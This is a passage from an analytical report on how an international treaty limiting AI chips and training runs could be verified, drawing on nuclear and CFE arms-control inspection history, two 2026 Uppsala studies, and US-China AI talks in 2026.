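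No measurement can determine how much certainty is enough, either. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither side based its number on seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. A chip treaty could fail over a similar gap if one government wanted to detect any hidden cluster of 1,000 chips and another would accept only the access needed to find 50,000.

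### Lessons from earlier inspections

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how American and Russian inspectors counted warheads under soft covers, which hid the design but not the number. Baker thinks AI chips could have an equivalent, such as a tamper-evident record of their activity that proves a run stayed below a limit without revealing the model. Engineers would need to develop that technology and make it affordable before a treaty could depend on it.

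Baker found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems for missile limits, nuclear test bans and nuclear nonproliferation. But only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations, so these systems have had few hard tests. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. International inspectors monitored declared nuclear sites but missed secret ones in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. Some of Iraq's secret work took place in buildings next to the ones they were inspecting.

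Carefully counting chips at declared data centres is therefore not enough. The CFE states could request challenge inspections elsewhere but seldom did. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires a host to let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours, but a majority of the council must approve first, and each state faces at most 20 such inspections a year.

Baker also advises beginning with a limited system that the parties can easily strengthen. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. A first chip agreement might cover only the largest data centres, provided the parties could later expand the inspectors' legal powers. The CFE's history supports this advice, since the Stockholm agreement of 1986 had accustomed both alliances to a few inspections before they negotiated hundreds.

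Two studies that Uppsala University published in 2026 looked for patterns across many more treaties. In one of them, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 agreements. States inspected each other in 95 percent of the bilateral cases. In treaties with many members, an international body's inspectors carried out the inspections in 47 percent of cases. The CFE Treaty had 22 members at signature but relied on national teams. This was workable because most members belonged to two blocs and NATO coordinated its side. An AI treaty with many independent members would have a greater need for a common inspectorate.

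International inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would make continuous monitoring the main check on AI, with visits when something looked wrong. This fits the arithmetic, since a site can do so much between visits. They would also let unusual data trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because governments often avoid accusing a state that has a powerful ally. But staffing would be difficult, because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

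The second study, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, found that nearly 40 percent of 128 arms control agreements had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues suggest that willing countries should start without the great powers, as 111 states did when they signed the ban on cluster munitions. That might help establish a norm against some autonomous weapons, but it would do little for a ceiling on chips because it would leave out the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI.

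### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that a human should always be involved (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

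This is a promise about how armies will use AI. It sets no numerical limit on chips or training runs and, unlike the CFE mandate of 1989, comes with no published commitment to inspections. MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty in stages begins with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs. The two governments have started on a channel but have not announced any agreement to give notice of training runs. Daley's scheme would also require them to let a joint body monitor those runs.

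The leaders also disagreed in public about rules for AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump saw regulation as a threat to innovation, while Xi wanted humans to stay in control of AI. The new American rule on rented chips took effect the day they met. Bessent said afterwards that keeping the technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Under a one-third limit on chips, Washington would have to give up part of that lead.
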